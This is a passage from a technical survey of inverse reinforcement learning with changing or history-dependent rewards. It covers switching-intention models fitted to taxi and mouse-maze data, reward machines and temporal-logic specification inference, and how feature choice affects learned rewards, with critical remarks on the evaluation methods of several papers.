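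where τ is the switching probability. It can depend on features of its own, separate from those in the reward. In one of their simulations, an agent heading for a destination may give up and turn back when it meets a barrier. The probability of carrying on is

eˣ / (1 + eˣ), with x = 12 − 11 · (1 if there is a barrier, 0 if not)

This is 73 per cent at a barrier and over 99.99 per cent elsewhere. The formula uses features, so it also gives a switching probability for states that no demonstration visited.

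The learner again uses EM. The E-step passes forwards and backwards along each recording to compute the probability of each reward at each step, and of each pair of successive rewards. The M-step uses these probabilities to update the starting probabilities, the reward weights and the switching weights separately. Afterwards, the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden states, finds the most probable sequence of rewards, which divides the recording into segments. Nguyen and colleagues run EM from 20 random starting points and keep the best result.

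This model can represent the courier who goes to the pharmacy first and then to the bank. One reward favours the pharmacy and the other the bank, and the courier switches between them on arrival, so the hidden reward serves as a memory of the last trip. The model can then give the correct order of trips a probability close to 1, whereas a single reward could give it no more than about ¼.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with Vroman's clustering, the special case in which the reward never switches. In two simulated 5 by 5 grids, the switching model scored clearly higher and came close to the likelihood of the true model. In the grid with barriers, they removed every recording that passed through one of the barrier states, and the switching model still accurately predicted the switching probability in that state.

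They then used 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same start and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. The features were six named roads and the distance to the destination, and the taxi's speed could affect switching between intentions. The model found two rewards. One had a weight of −49 on distance to the destination and corresponded to driving there directly. The other had a weight of only −9.2 on distance and large positive weights on two particular roads, which corresponded to a detour. Drivers on the detour tended to stay on it at low speed and switch to the direct route at high speed. Clustering produced two versions of the direct intention and did not find the detour.

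The taxi result is weaker evidence than the simulations because Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on all 59 trips, including the ones they had trained it on. A model that contains the other as a special case should fit the training data at least as well, even if no driver ever changed intention.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Since 2022, much of the work on changing rewards has used one dataset. The dataset covers ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty and had no port.

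Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change smoothly. They write it as

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ(t) uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a "goal map" that gives every place in the maze a reward, and αₖ(t) is the map's weight at time t. A prior keeps each weight close to its value one step earlier. With two maps and a 20-step trip, the learner has to estimate 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place and time would require 2,540.

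All trips share the same weights, so the method works only if the mice do similar things at similar times. Each mouse made over a hundred trips, but Ashwood and colleagues kept only 200 similar trips from the thirsty group and 207 from the other. Two maps were enough for each group. The thirsty mice had a "water" map and a "home" map, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the water port. The other mice had a "home" map and an "explore" map, and the "explore" map made many places rewarding but the entrance unattractive. On held-out trips, the method clearly outperformed two maximum-entropy methods with fixed rewards.

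#### Smooth changes or steps

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) argue that animals switch between distinct intentions instead of drifting from one to another. They model these switches as a Markov chain, in which the next intention depends only on the current one. They also argue that models based on the Chinese restaurant process represent persistence poorly, and often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them.

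Their method predicted behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' in both a simulated grid and the labyrinth. This is only weak evidence that intentions change in steps rather than gradually. The simulated agent switched in steps by design, and in the grid their method was ahead even when both methods had a single intention, so some of its advantage came from how it solves each IRL problem. Models with gradual change have also continued to appear. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers continuously varying reward weights w(t), but can compute them only when the states and actions are discrete.

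Another weakness of a Markov chain is that its switches don't depend on where the animal is. If a search for water lasts 20 steps on average, the chain ends about 10 per cent of searches within two steps, wherever the mouse is.

#### Switches that depend on place and history

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the switching probability depend on the animal's location, as Nguyen and colleagues had, and also let each reward depend on the last few locations. Their method, switching IRL (SWIRL), is unrelated to the robotics method of the same name, which divides tasks into segments.

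The researchers cut the thirsty mice's whole record into 238 stretches of 500 steps and trained on 80 per cent of it. Both additions improved the likelihood of the held-out data. With three intentions, the model found water, home and explore. A fourth raised the likelihood a little further, but mainly split "explore" into two similar maps, so they kept three.

The reward at the water port depended on where the mouse had just been. In explore mode, a mouse coming from elsewhere earned 0.7 for reaching the port. Once there, it earned 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because the port has just given its water. However, a memory of two locations can't measure 90 seconds, and models with a memory of three or four locations had an even higher likelihood.

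The second dataset came from mice wandering in an empty arena. Earlier researchers had labelled the recordings with short behaviours such as grooming, sniffing and running. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common behaviours and used 159 stretches of 300 steps. The best model had five intentions. A model with a single reward scored −2.206. If this score is the average natural-log likelihood per step, it is no better than guessing uniformly among the nine behaviours, which would score −2.197.

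Here, making the reward depend on history lowered the held-out likelihood. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice's behaviour depended only on the current state. But they also note that they merged repeated behaviours and dropped rare ones, so the time between steps varied widely. The lower likelihood could come from this data preparation rather than from how the mice behaved.

### A recurrent network for the current intention

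Hunger or frustration can build up over a long time, so the last two locations may not be enough to predict a switch. In PRISM, Sheng and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has received so far. At each step, it gives each of the K intentions a weight fₖ. The probability that intention k lies behind the step is then

fₖ · πₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(a | s)

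As in the earlier methods, EM alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the rewards and the network. Given the network's weights, each step's intention is independent of the others, so the E-step doesn't need a forward-backward pass. Any continuity in intention between steps has to come from the network, and in the labyrinth the researchers also penalised rapid changes in its output.

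Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent that becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood. They also report that it recovered state values most accurately under both intentions, reaching the goal and giving up, but their results support this only for giving up. For that intention, PRISM's average error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' method and 6.74 for a single reward. For reaching the goal, the single reward had the smallest error, 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

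On the same 238 stretches of mouse behaviour, PRISM with three intentions scored −0.65 per step and Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent for the mouse's actual move. The researchers also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM's segments matched approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments.

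The held-out log-likelihood kept rising as they added intentions:

| Intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice partly because the maze has two obvious goals and partly to allow a comparison with Ke and colleagues. They chose four for the robot arm because further intentions produced segments too short to name. Since they didn't choose the number for the mice by likelihood, or the number for the robot arm, it is less surprising that PRISM and the earlier model give the same intentions for the mice (water, home and explore).

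These scores have a more serious problem. At each step, the network's input includes the action the model is supposed to predict. If a mouse turns left or right at random at every junction, a forecast made without seeing the turn can't average better than ln ½, or −0.69. But a model with a "left" intention and a "right" intention can use the observed turn to put all its weight on the matching intention and score close to zero. If the reported likelihoods use these weights, they aren't forecasts, and the comparison with Ke and colleagues' model isn't fair. This would also help explain why more intentions keep raising the score. Giving the network only the earlier actions would fix the problem.

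### A switch, a mistake or a missing feature

The random mouse illustrates a general difficulty. When behaviour doesn't fit one reward, the agent may have changed its reward, made mistakes, or responded to something the features leave out.

The family car shows how far data can separate these explanations. One indifferent driver who takes the river road 52 per cent of the time could have produced all five weeks. After one round of EM, the two-driver model makes the same trips about 24 times as probable, although it has three parameters to fit instead of one. It fits better because the choices cluster by week. If the company had no record of which trips came from the same week, the two models would fit equally well.

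Now suppose there is only one driver, who always avoids the river road when it floods, and that floods last for weeks at a time. If nobody records the weather, this driver produces the same pattern as two drivers who take turns. More weeks of the same recordings can't separate the two explanations, but their predictions differ. If the river road floods next week, a single driver with fixed preferences will take the hill road, while the two-driver model gives no reason to expect that. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that separate clusters may hint at a missing feature that would explain all the demonstrations better.

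Nguyen and colleagues motivate their model with a driver who leaves the highway when an electronic toll comes into effect. They call this a change of intention, but a driver who has always disliked paying would do the same. They defend switching on the grounds that the agent often can't know tolls or traffic in advance, so it can't plan for them and has to react when it meets them. This is a good reason to use a switching model for prediction, but it doesn't show that the driver's preferences changed.

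Ashwood and colleagues attribute the mice's falling reward for water to satiation and fatigue. But a mouse that has just drunk gets nothing more from the water port for 90 seconds, so it has a reason to leave even if it is as thirsty as before. A fixed reward for drinking, with a state that records whether the port can give water, might explain much of the change.

Evidence that a demonstrator plans ahead could help distinguish a switch between rewards from a feature missing from the state. All these switching models compute the policy for each reward as if that reward would last forever. A driver who sets off early to avoid a toll that starts at noon is acting on a change that hasn't happened yet. This behavior fits a single reward with the time of day in the state better than a sudden change of intention.

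Models that infer reward switches should be tested separately on behaviour that contains mistakes. Ke and colleagues scrambled up to half of the states and actions in simulated training data, and their model still recovered the rewards and switches reasonably well with 30 per cent scrambled, so noise does not always hide real switches. The opposite test would use a noisy agent with one fixed reward and check whether the model infers switches that did not occur.

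Even when the goal really does switch, the timing can be unclear. As Ashwood and colleagues note, a single decision may reveal nothing about which goal is active. If the routes to the water port and to another goal share a corridor, a mouse in that corridor behaves the same way whichever goal it is pursuing.

Experiments that change one circumstance at a time can settle some of this. The two groups of mice differed in both thirst and whether they had a water port, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Giving both groups the same port would show how much of the reward for water depends on thirst.

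## Rewards with memory: reward machines and temporal logic

Picking up a parcel changes what a courier should do next, and a recording can show when the pickup happened. Models with hidden intentions infer such a change from the behaviour that follows it. A reward machine instead specifies the event that causes the change, so the reward can depend on what has already happened.

### A machine for collecting and delivering a parcel

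Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, define a reward machine by five parts:

- a finite set U of nodes, which are the machine's own states
- a starting node
- a set of labels for events, such as "at the shelf"
- a function δᵤ(u, ℓ), which gives the next node when label ℓ occurs at node u
- a function δᵣ(u, ℓ), which gives the reward at that moment

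A labelling function L connects the machine to the world by giving each state s a label L(s).

In the three-cell corridor, label the end cells "shelf" and "door" and the middle cell "neither". The machine for "collect the parcel, then deliver it" has three nodes:

| Node | Label that has an effect | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Shelf | Loaded | 0 |
| Loaded | Door | Finished | 1 |
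| Finished | None | Finished | 0 |

Every other label leaves the node unchanged and gives no reward. A robot that goes to the door first gets none, because "door" has no effect at the node Empty.

The reward depends on more than the cells, since a step from the middle to the door earns 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. Now treat each pair of cell and node as one state. When the robot takes action a in the pair (s, u), the next pair (s′, u′) has probability

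P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). Both depend only on the current pair, the action and the next cell. The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, called the product, and some stationary policy on them is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable value is 1 in the middle cell when loaded and 0.81 in the same cell when empty. The robot goes right in the first case and left in the second.

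The memory bit in the patrol example amounts to a machine with two nodes. Machines can also branch. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a miner who must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to market. Gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1, so the machine has a separate node for carrying each metal. A count of completed stages would not record which metal the miner has.

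If the designer already has the machine, maximum-margin methods need no change. The designer gives each combination of node and label its own feature, equal to 1 when that label occurs at that node. The parcel machine then has nine weights, the reward is linear in them, and Abbeel and Ng's loop can run on the product. The planner also takes future changes of reward into account, which the switching models don't. If the designer doesn't have the machine, finding it is the difficult part.

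### Learning a rule that successful runs obey

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) simplify the problem by giving each run a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They call the rule that separates successful runs from failed ones a specification. In their example, a robot on a grid must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps into water, it must step on a drying tile before it recharges.

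A reward based only on the robot's position can't capture the water rule, because whether the robot should enter a recharging tile depends on whether it is wet. A penalty on water would discourage good routes that cross water and then a drying tile. It would also give a robot that has slipped into the water no reason to dry off. A machine with three nodes (dry, wet, and recharged while wet) is enough to track the rule.

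Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, as

H[ (recharging ∧ P water) ⇒ (¬water S drying) ]

where H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since". In words, whenever a robot that has ever been in water recharges, it has not touched water since it last touched a drying tile.

#### Scoring a specification

To score a specification, let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and q the probability that a robot choosing actions at random would satisfy it. The researchers use a maximum-entropy model with a single feature, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It multiplies the probability of each run under random actions by p/q if the run succeeds, and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it fails. For n demonstrations, the specification's score is then approximately

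exp( n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

and it is zero if the demonstrator does worse than random.

If all five demonstrations satisfy the rule, this score is (1/q)⁵. The empty rule "anything goes" scores 1, a rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time scores 32, and one that it satisfies a tenth of the time scores 100,000.

The score therefore favours the strictest rule that the demonstrations obey. If the candidates included "repeat one of the five recorded runs exactly", that rule would score higher than every broader one. The designer's list of candidates prevents this by leaving such rules out. A later paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), handles chance outcomes better, and describes good prior probabilities as essential to avoid overfitting or to learn from only one or two demonstrations.

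#### The water rule and the lava

In the test, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, and it had to learn the water rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules. Because the method prefers stricter rules, a looser candidate can't score higher than a stricter one that accepts just as many demonstrations, so the search skips the looser one. The search computed q for only 172 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and found the exact water rule. The test covered only one task, and the candidates included the correct rule.

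Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show a learned reward that sends the robot into lava, but this failure is unrelated to memory. They removed the water from the grid and learned a reward with maximum-entropy IRL. The robot avoided the lava until they removed one recharging tile, which made a route through the lava its best option. With their discount factor of 0.69, a reward delayed by eight steps keeps only 5 per cent of its value, so the benefit of a shortcut can outweigh the penalty for lava. A larger penalty would keep the robot out of the lava in this grid without any memory.

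Specifications make tasks easier to combine. A robot that must satisfy two rules earns a reward of 1 only if it satisfies both, whereas the sum of two learned rewards depends on their relative scales. But a specification cannot directly express a goal that is a matter of degree, such as running as fast as possible.

Other methods use different sets of candidates. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) builds formulas from three templates. It recovered known specifications, including one for setting a dinner table, with up to 90 per cent similarity. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search classes of automata too large to list, but only over a few events that the designer defined in advance.

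### How far behaviour departs from a formula

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use a graded measure that, unlike a yes-or-no test, distinguishes a run that breaks a rule once from one that breaks it at every step. They work in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In LTL, the parcel task is F(shelf ∧ F door).

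Their violation cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is "always in the right lane" and the driver leaves the lane at steps 2 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the cost is 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or 1.40. A good formula has a much lower cost for the demonstrator than for an agent that acts at random. The search looks for short formulas that do well on this measure.

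Kasenberg and Scheutz tested two versions, one based on the states the demonstrator reached and one based on the actions they chose. In the first task, an agent always tries to reach a good state, but each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The state version found the correct formula, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy. The two formulas had the same score because the demonstrator almost never reached the good state. The action version found the correct formula in all 20 runs.

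In the second task, a robot with a limited battery had to clean a room, and the true formula was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Both versions returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean" in every run, but neither returned the true formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "the room is always clean" may describe the behaviour better, since it is shorter and leads to the same actions. The action version took about nine hours on this problem, which has only 77 states.

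Neither test needed a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an ordinary reward for the good state or the clean room would explain both demonstrators' behavior, and that IRL would probably find it faster. The experiments show that the search can work, but they don't show any advantage in tasks that require memory.

### Filling in a machine that a person has drawn

An engineer may know the stages of a task but not how much reward to give each one. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Zhou and Li (2022) let the engineer specify the reward machine without setting its reward values. Their machines can also count events, such as the number of times the agent has opened a door before finding the key.

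A sampler proposes values for the blanks, which turns the drawing into a complete reward machine. A neural network learns a second reward that separates the expert's runs from the learner's, much as in adversarial IRL. The method treats the network's reward as a noisy version of the machine's and adjusts the sampler to bring the two closer. It needs the network because the machine's output doesn't change smoothly with the values in the blanks, so ordinary gradient methods can't fit them directly. Meanwhile, the learner trains on the most likely machine.

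In one test, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked values, agents achieved nothing in 5 million steps. Adding the event counts helped, adjusting the values by hand helped more, and learning the values from ten demonstrations worked best. A single demonstration was enough for a good score. The learned values also sped up training in larger versions of the same maze.

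GAIL and another adversarial method scored close to zero on all three tasks in the study. Both used the same kind of recurrent reward network as Zhou and Li's method, so a lack of memory does not explain their failure, but they did not have the reward machine that the engineer had drawn. The engineer had also constrained the machine's missing reward values. For example, two particular rewards could not add up to more than zero, which can stop an agent from gaining reward by doing and undoing the same thing. Without any constraints, Zhou and Li's method failed on the two harder tasks, but constraining only the signs of the rewards restored its performance. The experiments therefore show that demonstrations can set the reward values in a good machine, but they do not show how a learner would find that machine.

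### Recovering the machine from behaviour

Shehab and colleagues infer the reward machine itself. They assume the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for the product MDP, so its action probabilities depend on the current state and node. The learner is given the environment and the labels, but not the rewards or the nodes.

The learner can use how the expert's choices depend on the past. Suppose the expert in the middle cell usually goes left after the history "door, neither" and right after "shelf, neither". The cell is the same, so the two histories must lead to different nodes. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint that any correct machine must meet. Histories followed by the same behavior may still lead to different nodes, because an expert may act identically at both.

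The method has three steps:

1. Collect all pairs of label histories, up to some length, after which the expert's action probabilities differ in the same state.
2. Look for a machine with one node that sends the two histories in every pair to different nodes. If none exists, try two nodes, then three, and so on.
3. Form the product of the environment and the machine, and run ordinary IRL on it to find the rewards.

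A satisfiability (SAT) solver carries out step 2. It searches for yes-or-no values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each value specifies whether a given label leads from one particular node to another.

#### How much history is enough

Shehab and colleagues prove that if the true machine has at most u_max nodes, histories of length |S| · u_max² are enough, where |S| is the number of states. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the situation at each step is a state, a true node and a candidate node, so there are at most |S| · u_max² situations. A longer history must repeat one, and cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves a shorter history that ends in the same situation. So if the candidate wrongly merges two long histories, it also wrongly merges two short ones.

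For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which differ only in the labels of the three nodes after the first. When a hallway was added between the rooms, the experiment used histories of nine steps, because the robot takes longer to reach every stage.

#### What behaviour cannot reveal

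Even unlimited history identifies the machine only up to policy equivalence, so two machines that produce the same behaviour in the given environment remain indistinguishable. Such machines can differ greatly, as one of Shehab and colleagues' tasks shows. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing.

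After success or failure, nothing the robot does affects its reward, so it acts at random. The learner therefore can't tell lasting success from lasting failure by the robot's later actions. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit when allowed four nodes, but only one, apart from renaming, when allowed three. A smaller machine can produce the same behaviour by giving the future reward for success all at once. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 forever is worth 10, so a machine could give 10 on success and 0.2 on failure and send both to the same final node. The behaviour would not change, but the machine would no longer record which outcome occurred, which would be a problem for anyone who later added a stage that should follow only success.

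#### When the labels are missing too

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner isn't given the labels either. It receives only the environment and the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of states, so the solver has to find which cells share a label as well as how the nodes connect. The same bound on history length holds.

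One task was to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding four dangerous cells. The method recovered the true machine and grouped the cells correctly from nine-step histories. It also succeeded on the four-room patrol, but there the nine-step histories produced 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes, so the researchers gave the solver only a random sample.

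Most of these histories are redundant, so the researchers also let the learner choose which ones to ask about. The learner starts with all machines that fit a set of short histories. It then looks for a pair of longer histories that about half the machines send to the same node and the other half to different nodes. If the expert's action probabilities differ after the two histories, the learner can rule out about half the machines. If they don't, it can't rule out any.

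On the patrol, six-step histories left 1,152 candidates. The learner then asked about 250 pairs at each greater length:

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

In the better of two settings, only the true machine and its renamings remained by 13 steps in 96.6 per cent of trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in memory because solving the initial six-step problem took 2,350 seconds.

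These queries require more of the expert than a demonstration does, because the learner needs the expert's action probabilities after a particular history, and a recording shows only one action. Estimating one probability to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 observations, and the nine-step patrol has 382,000 histories. Shehab and colleagues present the method as a foundation rather than a finished tool. Their earlier approach, which uses known labels, has an extension that tolerates errors in estimated probabilities, but the version without labels doesn't yet have one.

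### Why finding a machine is expensive

The number of possible machines grows very quickly with the number of nodes and labels. Four nodes and four labels allow 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, sets of connections. If the labels of 16 cells are also unknown, each set can be combined with any of 4¹⁶ labellings. A solver rules out most of these combinations without checking each one, but every experiment described here on recovering a machine from behaviour had at most 60 states.

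Noise can make the machine grow. If the learner treats every small difference in estimated probabilities as real, it must add nodes to explain differences that arose by chance. Corazza and colleagues describe the same problem in learners that observe rewards directly. When the rewards are noisy, either no machine fits or the learned one "explodes in size". They solve this by letting each transition give a random reward and treating small deviations from its average as noise.

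The other main difficulty is labelling. A mistaken feature in an ordinary reward affects the score at one time step, but a mistaken label can affect every step that follows. If a camera image of the door is labelled as the shelf, the parcel machine moves to Loaded while the robot is still empty-handed, and then rewards the robot as if it had delivered the parcel. *RM-VLM* reduces this risk by keeping a probability for each node. It uses a language model to write the machine from a description of the task and a vision-language model to label the images. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the labels and the machine together from images, but its learner observes the rewards, which are not available in IRL.

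### Norms that depend on the past

Many social rules depend on earlier events, such as borrowing a book or promising to keep a secret. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise the idea that IRL could guarantee ethical AI systems. They point to the "unavoidably temporal dimensions of norms and counterfactuals", and argue that a system must represent norms explicitly. Kasenberg and Scheutz summarise the criticism by saying that people may find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals may be too temporally complex for a reward function to represent.

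The second claim is right about a reward on a fixed state that omits the relevant past, but too strong for rewards in general, because a designer can add memory to the state. For the borrowed book, two nodes are enough, one for owing the book and one for owing nothing. Kasenberg and Scheutz's own method also adds memory to the state. It translates each formula into an automaton, pairs the automaton's state with the world's, and adds up discounted costs on the pairs. In a follow-up, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz explain how a learner can infer norms even from an agent that acts strictly on rewards, so norms and rewards can both describe the same behaviour.

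Memory answers only part of the criticism. Each independent obligation doubles the number of nodes, so tracking ten separate promises takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes. A record of the past also doesn't determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which matters for blame. The first claim, about understanding, is a stronger objection to a long list of weights than to a small machine with named events, because a person can read and correct the machine.

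Relying on demonstrations is a further problem, whatever form the reward takes. *AI Ethics*, a blog post about using IRL to teach robots morals, points out that people don't always do what is right, so their behaviour can't be the only source of moral norms. Some norms may also never come up in the recordings. If nobody in the data borrows a book, a reward machine fits the data equally well with or without the duty to return it, and a learner that chooses the smallest machine that fits will leave the duty out.

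## Choosing the features

A reward machine needs labels for the events that matter, just as a linear reward needs features, and a person usually has to choose them. If two states have the same features, every set of weights gives them the same reward, which is why counting the cells in each lane could not explain the carrier's trip. Learning the weights only determines how to trade off differences that the features record. In their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues still assume that the true reward is linear in the features before they introduce apprenticeship learning, maximum margin planning (MMP) and maximum entropy.

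### A missing feature

Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features can't express and never exceeds E in size. The discounted total of e(s) over a whole run is then at most E/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it adds this much to the expert's value and takes the same amount away from the learner's. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε therefore falls short by at most

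ε + 2E / (1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation". With γ = 0.9, an E of 0.01 lowers the value by at most 0.2, when the largest possible value is 10.

Leaving out the phase usually causes a larger error. For example, driving fast might be worth +1 per step to a warehouse robot while it is empty and −1 while it carries glass. If the only feature is "driving fast", the best single weight is 0, which makes the reward wrong by 1 whenever the robot drives fast. The bound then allows a loss of 20, which is the full difference between the best and worst possible values, so it guarantees nothing.

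### A place that stands in for a phase

A learner can also fit the demonstrations perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose the warehouse robot drives down a west aisle, picks up a glass vase, and carries it down an east aisle to a packing table. The demonstrator drives fast in the west aisle and slowly in the east aisle to protect the vase. The designer provides two features, "fast in the west aisle" and "fast in the east aisle".

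MMP gives these features weights of 1 and −1 when the loss counts the cells where a rival's speed differs from the demonstration's. The demonstration scores higher than every rival by the required margin, and the reward seems to handle the change of phase without any memory. Then the staff move the shelf to the start of the west aisle, so the robot carries glass through both aisles. The learned reward makes it drive through the west aisle at full speed.

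Adding the right features does not fix this by itself. In the old layout, "fast while empty" always equals "fast in the west aisle", and "fast while loaded" always equals "fast in the east aisle". The demonstrations determine only the sum of the weights on each matching pair. MMP prefers small weights, so it splits each sum evenly. A demonstration in the new layout separates the pairs:

| Features and training data | Fast in west | Fast in east | Fast while empty | Fast while loaded | Reward for rushing glass through the west aisle |
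|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places only, old layout | 1 | −1 | – | – | 1 |
| All four, old layout | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| All four, both layouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Redundant features also bias the learner towards whatever they describe. A single feature with weight a has a penalty proportional to a². Two identical features with weight a/2 each contribute the same amount to the reward, but their combined penalty is half as large.

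Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) found the same problem with a robot arm in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot had to learn to keep away from a laptop that stood next to a cup. When the training data consisted of examples of the arm being moved away, every model they tested learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood rather than the laptop itself, and so avoided the wrong place once the laptop moved.

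Their remedy is to replay the arm's motion unchanged while a person moves the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable. Because only the laptop moves, the improvement must come from its new position. Trained on this data, a model that used the arm's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one. Two models that were more flexible marked too wide an area as off limits. The researchers produced all the training data themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method.

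### The price of more features

One way to avoid missing a feature is to include many, for example by giving every phase its own copy of each feature. However, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features. Take ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, which allows an average shortfall of 0.1 per step when rewards never exceed 1, and δ = 0.05, a 5 per cent chance of failure. For k features, the bound is then 200k × log(40k). With ten features, this is 2,000 × log(400), or about 12,000 demonstrations. Copying the ten features for each of four phases gives 40 features and raises the bound to 8,000 × log(1,600), or about 59,000.

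These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and real tasks can need far fewer. At the same settings, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for the 15 features in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, where they used one two-minute recording per driving style. It is about 100,000 for the 64 features of their grid, where a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

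The bound also overestimates the demonstrations needed for phase-specific features, because it lets every feature be active at every step, while a feature tied to one phase can be active only in that phase. If each phase always takes up a quarter of the discounted time, the same proof gives a requirement of only about 15,000 demonstrations for the 40 features, even if the weights in each phase may separately add up to 1. So splitting the features need not require many more demonstrations when the designer knows the phases, but it is harder to know what to split them by.

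### Building features from simpler ones

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng listed automatic feature construction as an open problem, and researchers soon proposed several methods for it. These methods still compute the reward from the current state, so they can't identify the phase if the state doesn't record whether the warehouse robot is loaded. If the state does record the load, they may construct a feature that rewards speed differently when the robot is loaded, which a weighted sum of "fast" and "loaded" can't express.

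#### Boosting

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extends MMP with boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones. In each round, the planner finds the strongest rival to the teacher's path under the current reward. States on the rival path are treated as examples of where the reward is too high, and states on the teacher's path as examples of where it is too low. A simple classifier or regression learns to separate the two groups, and its output becomes a new feature. The paper applies the method, MMPBoost, to outdoor mobile robots and legged locomotion.

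If the basic measurements include "loaded", a decision tree could split first on load and then on speed. Without it, a cell that the teacher crosses fast on one leg of a trip and slowly on the other gives the classifier contradictory examples. Good basic measurements are therefore still essential. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* about a 2007 version that used regression trees, and add that that version did much worse than later methods when the demonstrators weren't experts.

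#### Logical combinations and Gaussian processes

Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun proposed two alternatives. Their 2010 method joins simple features with "and", so it could build "fast and loaded" from "fast" and "loaded". Bobu and colleagues note that the method works well with discrete states but doesn't suit continuous ones, and that someone still has to provide the simple features.

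The other method, from Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, drops the weighted sum. It estimates rewards at a limited set of reference points and fills in the rest by similarity, so states with similar features get similar rewards. In the usual notation,

r(s) = k(s)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

where u lists the rewards at the reference points, k(s) measures how similar state s is to each of them, and K measures how similar they are to one another.

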